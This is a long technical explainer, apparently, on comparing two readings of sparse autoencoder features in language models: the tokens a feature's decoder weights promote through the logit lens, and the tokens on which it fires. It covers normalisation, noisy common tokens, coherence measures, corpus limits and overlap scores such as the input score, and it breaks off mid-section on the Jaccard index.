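# Do the weights and the activations of a sparse autoencoder feature tell the same story?

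## Sparse autoencoder features and the two ways of reading them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model, the vectors that the model computes as it processes text. The autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, or sometimes a latent, and researchers hope that it will stand for a single concept, such as a word, a topic or a programming language. Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. One way is to use the feature's weights to find the words it pushes the model toward. Another is to run a lot of text through the model and find the words that activate the feature most strongly.

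Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe two features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. These methods agree on the first feature and disagree on the second. The five words that the weights of feature 9508 in layer 8 favour most are all forms of "primary", with and without capitals or a leading space, and the feature fires on those same words in real text. The top five words for feature 8827 in layer 22 are all forms of "hair", but none of the words on which it fires most strongly is among the twenty that its weights favour most. Arad and colleagues measure this overlap with an input score, which is 0.82 for the "primary" feature and 0 for the "hair" feature.

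It is unclear what to call feature 8827. It might fire on words that tend to come just before "hair", in which case the two readings describe the same concept, or it might fire on something unrelated to hair. The same layer, layer 22, has at least one other candidate for a hair feature. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dashboards for autoencoder features, lists feature 9947, which GPT-4o-mini labelled "terms related to hair and hair care products" from the text that activates it. Searching for a hair feature by activations could therefore turn up a different feature than searching by weights. When the two readings of a single feature differ, either one of them is wrong or incomplete, or the feature does not have one meaning.

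### Tokens, the residual stream and the vocabulary matrices

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, according to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). It has separate tokens for "Primary" and "primary", and for "primary" with and without a leading space, so variants of a single word can fill the top five places in a feature's token list.

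The model begins by looking up each token in its embedding matrix, $W_E$, which holds one row of numbers per token. In Gemma-2-2B a row has 2,304 numbers. That row is the starting value of a running vector, the residual stream, which the model keeps for each position in the text and passes through its 26 layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in one layer as follows, leaving out the normalisation steps:

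$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

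After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one column per token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of the vector with that token's column. The logit is large when the two point the same way. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. At each position, the model therefore takes in one token and predicts the next. At the word "primary", the residual stream starts as the embedding of "primary" and should end up pointing toward likely next tokens such as "school".

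Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$. Gemma 2 and the older GPT-2 have tied embeddings, while Llama-3.1-8B learns two separate matrices. In a tied model, the same vector represents "primary" as an input and scores it as an output. A feature that only registers that the current word is "primary" will therefore appear to promote "primary" as the next word when projected onto the vocabulary. That prediction would rarely be right, since people seldom write the word twice in a row. Arad and colleagues found that when they strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model mostly wrote "school", as though it were continuing from "primary".

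### What the autoencoder computes

The autoencoder sits outside the language model. Researchers freeze the model, collect its activation vectors at one place (here the residual stream after a given layer), and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. For an activation vector $x$, Arad and colleagues write its two steps as

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

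Here $a$ is a list of feature activations, one number for each feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the numbers in $a$ to zero. A common choice is JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero.

The same equations are easier to interpret one feature at a time. Write $e_i$ for feature $i$'s row of the encoder matrix and $d_i$ for its column of the decoder matrix:

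$$a_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

The encoder direction $e_i$, together with the bias $b_i$ and the threshold, determines when the feature fires and how strongly. The decoder direction $d_i$ determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Many authors identify a feature with its decoder direction alone. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* for treating it as the pair, because the encoder direction reads from the residual stream, the decoder direction writes to it, and either can be interpretable without the other.

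Training balances two aims. The loss that Zhang and colleagues give is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activations, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from few features. Newer variants enforce sparsity in other ways, but the trade-off is the same. The autoencoders Arad and colleagues studied have about 16,000 features each, roughly seven times the width of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. In the configuration Neuronpedia lists for layer 22, about 72 features are active per token on average.

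Neither term in the loss involves the unembedding matrix or anything else the model does after the layer the autoencoder is trained on, so training gives the autoencoder no information about which tokens its features promote.

### Reading the weights and reading the activations

A weight-based reading starts from the decoder direction. The analyst applies the model's final normalisation to $d_i$, multiplies by the unembedding matrix, and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary:

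$$\ell(f_i) = W_U^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

This operation is called the vocabulary projection, or logit lens. The highest-scoring tokens are the projected tokens, and Arad and colleagues keep the top twenty. The calculation needs no text, and it estimates which next tokens become more likely when the feature fires. The estimate covers only the direct path from the feature to the output. Layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is followed by seventeen more layers, and any of them may respond to the feature and change the output. Liu and Deng also project the encoder direction onto the embedding matrix to get a second weight-based list, which contains the input tokens that should activate the feature. In the literature, a weight-based reading usually means the decoder's list, as with "primary" and "hair" above.

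For an activation-based reading, the analyst runs a large body of text through the model, records $a_i$ at every token, and collects the passages where it is highest. The token with the highest value in each passage is a peak token. A person, or more often another language model, then looks for what the passages have in common and writes a short description. This reading shows how the feature behaves on real text, including the effects of context, which a projection of the weights cannot show. But as Liu and Deng point out, it is correlational. It shows when a feature is present, but not what would change in the model if the feature were absent.

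Neuronpedia shows the results of both methods on the same dashboard. For one feature, the strongest activations are all on the word "general", in phrases such as "culture in general", and an automatic label describes the feature as "general concepts". The tokens with the highest logits are "relativity" and "izations", with "anesthesia" and "aviation" a little further down. Each of these can follow "general", as in "general relativity" and "generalizations", so the feature fires on a word and promotes the ways it might continue. The two lists have no tokens in common, so a score that counts shared tokens would be zero, as it is for the "hair" feature, even though the lists are related.

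### Why people expect the readings to agree

Training is part of the reason. If an activation vector contains some amount of the direction $d_i$, the autoencoder reduces its error by adding that amount back, which requires its encoder to detect $d_i$. Training therefore pushes the encoder direction to respond to the same thing that the decoder direction restores, and Liu and Deng report that the two are highly aligned in the Gemma 2 autoencoders. They are still separate parameters, and the loss does not require them to be equal. Even when they are aligned, the tokens may still not match, because a direction can enter the residual stream in more than one way. The "hair" direction could be there because the current word is "hair", or because earlier layers have predicted that "hair" is coming next.

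The other reason is a standard that researchers set for a good feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) wrote that a decomposition into features is useful if people can interpret both when a feature is active and what it does downstream, and that the second "should be consistent with" the first. Since the autoencoder never uses the later parts of the model in training, sensible downstream effects are independent evidence that the model really uses the feature. Activations alone are weaker evidence. When the researchers randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the result, they still got many features that fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". A clear activation-based reading can therefore reflect only the text and nothing the model has learned.

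Their best examples met the standard. One feature fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and the tokens it promoted most were also Arabic. Another fired on DNA sequences and promoted fragments like "AGT" and "GCC". In a broader test, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from its activations, then used it to predict whether the feature promoted a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for single neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

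These cases were favourable, and Bricken and colleagues said they had picked the detailed examples because they were easy to analyse. Arabic text is usually followed by more Arabic text, and DNA by more DNA, so a feature for that kind of context can fire on and promote the same sort of token. A feature for a single word usually can't, because a word is rarely followed by itself. Even the Arabic feature matches less neatly at the level of tokens, because the model splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The feature typically fires on the last token of a character, whereas the tokens it promotes include ones that begin a character. The language model also had only one layer, so a feature's effect on the logits was close to linear and the weights described it almost completely. The same can't be assumed for a feature at layer 8 of a 26-layer model.

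### Where the two readings came from

The logit lens is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist multiplied GPT-2's residual stream at intermediate layers by the matrix that the model uses at the end, and found that the resulting tokens often made sense as rough guesses at the next token. After the text "an aut", for instance, the guess partway through the model was "oreceptor", and only later did it become the correct "oregressive". The tokens decoded from early layers almost never looked like the input word. nostalgebraist warned that the lens gives a partial view, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) supported this, reporting that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

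Bricken and colleagues then presented both readings side by side for thousands of features. Their autoencoder worked on the neurons of the feed-forward block, so their projection needed an extra step through that block's output weights to reach the vocabulary. The following year, Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the lens to features of the residual stream in GPT-2 small. They looked at the whole distribution of scores as well as the highest ones. For most features, the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, with a few outliers that often formed a recognisable group.

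The two readings of one of their features were hard to combine. The feature promoted girls' names and often fired on female names, most strongly on the second piece of a name the tokenizer had split in two, such as the "ole" in "Carole". Bloom and Lin could not tell what was happening, partly because GPT-2 has tied embeddings. They also cautioned that a feature's direct effect on the logits is not its whole effect.

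This earlier work concerns small models, but the basic operations have hardly changed, and newer work mostly adds to them. *Query Lens*, a method from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the encoder to interpret a feature's inputs and the decoder to interpret its outputs. It is also meant to include effects that pass through later parts of the model. Automatic labels have changed too, in a way that affects comparisons between the two readings. One labelling method on Neuronpedia shows the labelling model the ten tokens with the highest logits along with the text around the strongest activation. A label from that method already mixes both readings, so its agreement with the weights is not evidence that the activations agree with the weights.

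## Making the two token lists

Comparing the two readings of a feature requires two lists of tokens. The projected tokens come from the feature's weights, and the peak tokens come from its activations on real text. Researchers make these lists differently, and their choices affect which tokens are included. Two people can therefore find different amounts of agreement between the lists for the same feature without either making a mistake.

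### From the decoder direction to the projected tokens

The weight-based list comes from the vocabulary projection. The analyst normalises the decoder direction, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. One matrix multiplication gives the scores for every feature in the autoencoder.

Not everyone includes the normalisation. Arad and colleagues and Liu and Deng apply it, and so do Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Bloom and Lin leave it out. So do EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that released a tool for labelling features in 2024, and Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

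In Gemma 2, the final normalisation divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a gain $g_j$ that the model learned in training:

$$\text{LN}(x)_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j}{\text{rms}(x)}, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The division changes the size of the scores but not their order. In Gemma-2-2B, where $n$ is 2,304, a decoder direction of length 1 has a root-mean-square size of 1/48, so dividing by it multiplies every score by 48. The gains can change the order because they scale some coordinates more than others, so leaving out the normalisation can give a different list.

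During a real forward pass, the model normalises the whole residual stream, and the feature contributes only $a_i d_i$ to it. If we treat the divisor as fixed, the feature's direct contribution to the logits is

$$\frac{a_i}{\text{rms}(x)}\; W_U^{\top}(g \odot d_i)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. This puts the tokens in the same order as projecting the direction by itself. The projected list is therefore right about which tokens the direct path favours, but the scores don't show how far any logit will move. That depends on how strongly the feature fires and on everything else in the stream at that position.

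GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned bias vector at the end. The bias is the same for every feature, so it raises the same tokens in every list. The model adds it whether or not the feature fires, so it isn't part of the feature's effect. An analyst who normalises GPT-2 features should therefore leave the bias out.

Liu and Deng checked whether normalising a single direction out of context distorts their results. They computed attention scores for the features of Gemma-2-9B with and without the normalisation, across 128 attention heads. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.88 and 0.99 in each layer. This supports their attention results, but they did not run the same check on the token lists. That check would involve making a list both ways and counting how many of the top $k$ tokens appear in both.

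The token lists can also be made with different matrices. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the decoder and unembedding matrix with other pairings, including ones that start from the encoder direction. They had a language model describe each feature from its token list and checked whether sentences written to fit the description activated the feature more than unrelated sentences did. In the larger of their two comparisons, descriptions based on the unembedding matrix passed for 41% of 260 Gemma-2-2B features, and those based on the embedding matrix passed for 37%. The two matrices are the same in Gemma 2, so the gap must come from something else, such as the normalisation or chance variation in the descriptions. A better reason to use the unembedding matrix is that the model uses it to turn the residual stream into predictions.

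### Tokens that turn up in every list

A token can appear in a feature's list for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, a blog post about Google's older Gemma 2B model, describes an extreme case. Ranking tokens by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and a given vector kept producing roughly the same hundred tokens, in roughly the same order, whatever the vector was. They were the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings.

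A likely explanation is that embeddings have a large part in common. Write each token's vector as $u_t = m + r_t$, where $m$ is the centroid and $r_t$ is whatever distinguishes that token from the average. The cosine similarity between a feature direction $d$ and the token is

$$\cos(d, u_t) = \frac{d \cdot m + d \cdot r_t}{\lVert d \rVert\,\lVert m + r_t \rVert}$$

If $d$ has a large component along $m$, tokens with a small $r_t$ score highly because they point almost entirely along $m$. The tool in the blog post adds the centroid to every feature vector by default, so they all have such a component.

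The usual vocabulary projection takes a dot product, which is the numerator of this fraction. The term $d \cdot m$ is then the same for every token, so it can't affect the order or favour tokens near the centre. Tokens with long vectors have an advantage because they can reach more extreme scores. An analyst therefore needs to know which measure a study used. Cho and colleagues, for example, rank tokens by cosine similarity when they search for single-word features using only the weights.

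The blog post's remedy is to divide a token's cosine distance from the feature by its cosine distance from the centroid and look for the smallest values, which pushes the central tokens down the list. This worked well for features that respond to a particular word, but the settings often needed adjusting for each feature, which makes the method hard to automate.

Tokens that recur in many lists aren't always a nuisance. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) compares the vectors that a model computes for contexts with its unembedding matrix, as the model does when it predicts. The recurring tokens there were frequent ones that it makes sense to predict often. In comparisons between vocabulary vectors, the recurring tokens looked like noise. A decoder direction is neither a context vector nor a vocabulary vector, so these results don't settle which kind of recurring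 token to expect in its list.

A simple check is to count how many features have each token in their lists. With 16,384 features, 20 tokens per list and a vocabulary of 256,128, a token appears in 1.3 lists on average. If a token appears in several hundred, it is little help in interpreting any one of those features. The analyst can drop such tokens, or subtract each token's average score over all features from its score for each feature.

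### How many tokens to keep

Arad and colleagues keep 20 tokens, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues keep the 50 highest and the 50 lowest. Even 50 tokens are less than 0.02% of Gemma 2's vocabulary.

No single list length suits every feature. The top five tokens for the "primary" feature from the previous section are all forms of one word. Once such forms run out, the remaining places can go to tokens that the feature barely promotes, so a longer list mostly adds noise. Other features promote a whole class of tokens, and a short list shows only part of it. For example, feature 89 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small seemed from its dashboard to promote tokens made of a space and two capital letters. When Bloom and Lin plotted its scores for the whole vocabulary, they found that it promoted all-capitals tokens in general. It also tended to help the model's predictions just before longer words in capitals,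 which supports the broader interpretation.

Some features don't have a meaningful top twenty tokens. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin describe "partition features", which raise the logits of about half the vocabulary and lower those of the other half, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. They looked for these features by calculating the spread, skewness and tail thickness of each feature's scores across the vocabulary.

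Bloom and Lin also used a test from genetics to check whether a feature promotes a particular set of tokens, such as the 2,775 all-capitals tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The test goes through all the tokens from the highest score to the lowest, adding to a running total for each token in the set and subtracting for each token outside it. A large total means that the set is concentrated near one end of the ranking. The analyst doesn't have to choose $k$, but does have to choose the sets beforehand, and these can include tokens that don't belong. The automatic tagger that Bloom and Lin used to find verbs ending in "-ing" included "Viking" and "String". Sets can also overlap. One feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, partly because many English verbs have the same form for both.

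The bottom of the ranking shows which tokens the feature suppresses. These are often uninterpretable, even when the top tokens have a clear theme. For example, one of Bloom and Lin's features promoted words from statistics, but the tokens it suppressed had no evident pattern. They found an apparent exception in a feature that promoted "Mr" and men's names. It often fired on punctuation after a male pronoun, and its ten lowest tokens were mostly related to women, which suggests that the feature separates male from female continuations. Input scores use only the top of the list, so an analyst who wants to use the suppressed tokens has to inspect them separately.

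### Checking that a list is coherent

The vocabulary projection gives twenty top tokens for any direction, even a random one, so it helps to check whether the tokens in a list have anything in common before comparing the list with the activations. Liu and Deng tried 23 measures of this and chose three that were only moderately correlated with each other.

Their first measure compares spelling. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Liu and Deng turn it into a similarity $s$ by comparing it with the length of the longer string:

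$$s(t,t') = 1 - \frac{D(t,t')}{L(t,t')}$$

Here $D$ is the edit distance between the tokens $t$ and $t'$, and $L$ is the number of characters in the longer token. The measure is the average of $s$ over every pair of tokens in the top ten.

Ignoring leading spaces, "hair" and "hairs" differ by one letter out of five, so their similarity is 0.8. But the similarity of "PRIMARY" and "primary" is 0, because every letter differs. Translations cause the same problem. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B has several forms of "your" in its top ten, along with Thai, Korean and Lithuanian equivalents.

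The second measure can detect these cases. It is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens, so it is high when the model represents the tokens as related, regardless of their spelling.

The third is the entropy of the 100 highest scores, after a softmax has turned them into weights $p_i$ that add up to 1:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one token has all the weight and about 4.6 if all 100 share it equally. A low value means that a few tokens have most of the weight. Unlike the other two measures, entropy depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. When Liu and Deng left out the normalisation, the entropies of most features clustered near the maximum, as expected when the scores are dozens of times smaller.

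None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, because the values vary smoothly from feature to feature. Liu and Deng therefore chose one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model and used its medians as cutoffs for all the other layers. For Gemma-2-2B they chose layer 16, which gave cutoffs of 0.157 for spelling, 0.292 for cosine similarity and 0.612 for entropy. Two tokens that split the weight 70 to 30 have an entropy of about 0.61. A feature counts as "semantic" if it does better than all three cutoffs.

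On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. The rate was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. The middle dip fits with *Circuit Insights* (2025), which labels features from their weights and found layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the hardest to interpret that way. Layer 21 was much easier, and many of its features linked a word to a predictable next word, as in "apologize for". The high rate in the early layers may partly reflect Gemma 2's tied embeddings, which give a coherent list even to a feature that only registers the current word. Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, has almost no passing features in those layers.

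The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cutoffs. By construction, half the features in the calibration layer pass each test. When Liu and Deng loosened the cutoffs from the median to the 25th percentile, about 50% of features passed in both Gemma models. At the 75th percentile, only 10% did. The U-shape depends less on the cutoffs, because the layers kept nearly the same order across this range.

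Liu and Deng also compared their classifier with a language model. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of each feature and asked whether the tokens shared one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the classifier's with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For Gemma-2-2B, the classifier and Llama gave the same answer 91% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.82.

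This agreement is weaker than it looks, because half of the sampled features passed all three tests and the other half failed all three. The judge never had to classify a feature that passed only one or two tests, where disagreement is most likely. It also received only the token list, with no text on which the feature fired. The pass rates and the kappa are therefore evidence only about the lists, and a feature could pass every test and still fire on something unrelated to its tokens.

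A list that fails the tests can still be meaningful. The "general" feature from the previous section promotes tokens such as "relativity" and "anesthesia", which have little in common in spelling or meaning. Its list would probably fail the first two tests, even though the tokens are sensible continuations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that a vocabulary projection can only describe features that tokens can express. It may not work for a feature that responds to a token's position in the text, for example, but EleutherAI found that such features make up less than 0.1% of the features in any layer of GPT-2.

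### Collecting the peak tokens

The activation-based list requires a body of text and the feature's activation at every token in it. Arad and colleagues use activations that Neuronpedia had already computed. For each feature, they take 20 to 100 texts in which it fires strongly and keep one peak token from each. Unlike the projected list, this list can contain the same token many times.

The corpus limits what the list can contain. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Neuronpedia uses a sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would have about three examples in that sample, far short of the 20 that Arad and colleagues require. The results of Arad and colleagues therefore only cover features that fire reasonably often. Larger samples take more computation, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that even with Neuronpedia's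 small sample, describing all the feed-forward features of Gemma-2-2B from activations takes about 140 times as much computation as describing them from the vocabulary projection.

Researchers call a feature dead if it never fires on the sample. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 autoencoders are dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that were dead in Neuronpedia's data. They built prompts from the tokens at the top and bottom of each feature's vocabulary projection, and from the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature. They found at least one prompt that worked for 62% of the dead features from the residual stream and 9% of those from the feed-forward blocks. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was the beginning-of-text marker followed by just one of these tokens.

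Many of the features in the residual stream therefore had no activation-based reading because of the corpus, even though their weights had already given a usable one. The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and counted one activation as a success, so the experiment shows that these features can fire, but not what they mostly fire on or whether the two readings agree.

The way the autoencoder computes activations also matters. Cho and colleagues used each feature's top activations to look for features that respond to a single word, and found almost none in the Llama Scope autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. They put this down to a conversion from one activation function to another, which altered the distribution of activation values. When they searched using the weights instead, they found 2,872.

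### One token or its context

Keeping one token per text makes the two lists easy to compare, but it discards the context. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Its peak token is always "stop", so its list would match that of a feature that fires on every "stop". Another feature they describe fires on whole idioms, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". A list with one token from each idiom would look random.

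A peak token may not activate the feature by itself. The GPT-2 feature for women's names from the previous section fires on the "ole" in "Carole", but Bloom and Lin found that "Carol" made it fire and "ole" alone did not. Peak tokens are often word fragments like this. Among the 294,912 features in a set of GPT-2 small autoencoders, Cho and colleagues found 4,227 whose strongest activations came mostly from one token. Only 364 of these fired on a token that starts with a space, which marks the start of a new word.

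EleutherAI tested whether a feature depends on context. They selected features with at most 20 different tokens among their strongest activations. For each of these tokens, they made two nonsense sentences by combining it with 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, then counted how often the feature still fired. They ran this test on 1,000 features sampled from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2, and a substantial share of those in the early layers kept firing. These features respond to the peak token itself, so listing their tokens without context loses little information. For a feature that fails the test, the analyst should keep the surrounding text next to the list.

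Other evidence suggests that many features depend on context. In *Circuit Insights*, descriptions based on activations did better on one measure, purity, than descriptions based on the tokens that the weights pick out. The paper attributes this to many features depending on context, which its weight-based method can't detect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that many features stopped firing on their own examples when the researchers cut the text to ten tokens on either side.

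### Strong and weak activations

Peak tokens come from the texts where a feature fires most strongly, and these texts may not be typical of the feature. EleutherAI had a language model label 350 GPT-2 features, then tested each label on texts from every tenth of the feature's activation range. The labels fit worst where activations were weakest, especially in smaller autoencoders.

One possible reason is that weak activations are mostly noise. Another is that the feature responds to something broader than its strongest examples suggest. EleutherAI's results give some support to the second explanation. Labels based only on the top examples were too narrow and did worse than labels based on examples from the whole activation range. If weak activations were pure noise, adding them should not have helped. A list of peak tokens is likely to be too narrow in the same way. If a feature fires most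 strongly on "primary" and more weakly on "elementary" and "secondary", a list from its top 20 texts might contain only "primary".

Researchers choose a feature's activating examples in different ways. Bricken and colleagues took 49 examples from different parts of the activation range. Tian and colleagues took the ten strongest and sampled five more from further down, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Cho and colleagues used only the top 20 tokens. To compare a feature's activations with its weights, it makes sense to make one list from the strongest activations and another from the whole range. If only the first list matches the projected tokens, the match holds for the feature's strongest activations but not for its ordinary behaviour.

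### Counting the tokens

The analyst must then decide what counts as the same token. Cho and colleagues remove the leading space and ignore capitalization before counting, so "Primary" and " primary" are one item. When they detect features from activations, they also merge inflected forms that share a stem. The analyst should apply the same rules to both lists. Otherwise, a feature could fire on "Primary" and promote " primary" without the two counting as a match.

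Common tokens are a bigger problem, since a comma or "the" can appear among the peak tokens just because it is so frequent in the text. In Pythia, a small open language model, EleutherAI found a feature that fired on function words and punctuation, and the language model labelling it found no pattern. Its top projected tokens were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, so it seems to promote female pronouns where one could come next. A raw count of its peak tokens would give a list of the most common tokens in English.

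One way to correct for this is to divide a token's share of the peak tokens by its share of the whole corpus:

$$\text{enrichment}(t) = \frac{\text{count of } t \text{ among the peaks} \,/\, \text{number of peaks}}{\text{count of } t \text{ in the corpus} \,/\, \text{size of the corpus}}$$

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the corpus and 10 of the 100 peak tokens. Its enrichment is only 2. For the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues described, the same calculation gives Arabic script an enrichment of about 620.

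The correction goes too far for very rare tokens. A token that occurs once in 3.2 million, and happens to be one of 100 peaks, has an enrichment of 32,000. A minimum count, such as three peaks, removes most of these chance results. Arad and colleagues use raw counts in their input score, so a common token counts as much as a rare one. The choice between raw counts and enrichment makes little difference for features that fire on a particular word, like "primary", but it can give completely different lists for features that fire on common words or punctuation.

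### Texts on which the feature does not fire

The peak-token list comes only from texts on which the feature fired, so it can't show how often the feature fails to fire on similar texts. Suppose one feature fires whenever a text mentions watermelons and another fires on only half of such texts. Both could have "watermelon" as every peak token, and both could match their projected tokens perfectly.

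Tian and colleagues call the missing quantity feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. To estimate it, they collect 15 short excerpts for each feature from 2 million tokens of text. They give the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, ask it for ten new texts like them, and measure the share on which the feature fires. They don't include a written description of the feature because early trials with automatic descriptions produced fewer texts that activated it, and some descriptions were too general.

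They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but some with high interpretability scores did not. Of 1,347 such features, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 (2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer. The activating examples don't show which features these are, and sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.24) and hardly at all with how often a feature fires.

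Low sensitivity could also mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To rule this out, the researchers had people compare 62 of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature, without telling them which texts were generated. They rated 79% of the generated texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature, and rated only one generated text as unrelated. The features seem to have missed texts that a person would expect them to activate on.

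Part of the explanation may be that narrower features activate in place of broader ones. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a "math" feature may not activate on a passage about algebra if an "algebra" feature already covers it. This would fit with their finding that larger autoencoders have lower sensitivity, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million.

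These averages leave out features with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened the examples. These exclusions removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79% from the largest ones. The averages therefore describe more common features that depend less on long contexts. The test counts only whether a feature fires, not how strongly, so a feature that fires weakly on every new text would get a perfect score.

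## Computing the overlap and the score that chance would give

Several formulas measure how far a feature's list of projected tokens agrees with its list of peak tokens, and the same two lists can score 0.91 on one formula and 0.125 on another. When interpreting a score, it helps to know the highest score the lists allow and the score unrelated lists would get.

To illustrate the differences, take an invented feature that fires on forms of the verb "have". The analyst collects one peak token from each of 45 texts and gets " have" 30 times, " has" 8 times, " had" 3 times and four unrelated words once each. The projected tokens are the top 20 for a real feature, number 6824 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, which Arad and colleagues print in full. They are " have", " has" and " had", nine other spellings of the same words (such as " HAVE" and "Has"), the word " been", the fragment " hav", and six words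 from Indonesian, Greek, Dutch and Italian.

### Counting occurrences

The input score is the share of the peak tokens that also appear among the projected tokens:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

Here $\ell$ is the list of 20 projected tokens and $T$ contains the peak tokens. Arad and colleagues call $T$ a set, which strictly means that each token appears in it only once, but it is unclear whether they drop repeats. If repeats count, the invented feature scores 41/45, or 0.91. If they don't, $T$ has seven members, three of which are in $\ell$, and the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

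Arad and colleagues keep repeated peak tokens, as their printed scores show. The real "have" feature scores 0.911 and the "primary" feature 0.822. The simplest fractions that round to these values are 41/45 and 37/45, so the two features had at least 41 and 37 matches. A list of 20 projected tokens can match at most 20 distinct peak tokens, so some of the matches must be repeats. A third score, 0.867, could be 13 distinct tokens out of 15, but 39/45 also rounds to it and fits the other two scores.

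Because the score counts occurrences, a few stray words barely change it for a feature that fires on "have" in most of its top texts. But a single token can also account for the whole score. Suppose another feature fires on a comma in 40 of 45 texts, and the comma is 19th among its projected tokens, surrounded by unrelated words. Its input score is 0.89, almost as high as that of the "have" feature. The analyst can distinguish such cases by reporting how many distinct tokens the lists share, which is one for the comma feature and three for the "have" feature.

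The score also moves in smaller steps when there are more texts. The steps are 0.05 with 20 texts, the minimum that Arad and colleagues accept, and 0.01 with 100 texts. Two of their features have an input score of 0.023, which is probably one match among 43 or 44 peak tokens.

### Comparing the lists as sets

Other measures ignore how often the feature fires on each token. Let $P$ be the set of projected tokens and $Q$ the set of distinct peak tokens. The simplest comparison cuts both lists to their top $k$ tokens and divides the number they share by $k$:

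$$O_k = \frac{|P_k \cap Q_k|}{k}$$

To compute $O_k$, the analyst has to rank the peak tokens, for example by how many texts each one came from. For the invented feature, the top five peak tokens are the three verb forms and two of the unrelated words. The top five projected tokens are " have", " has", "have", " Have" and " had". The lists share three tokens, so $O_5$ is 0.6. At $k = 20$ they still share only three, so the overlap falls to 0.15.

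The Jaccard index divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists together:

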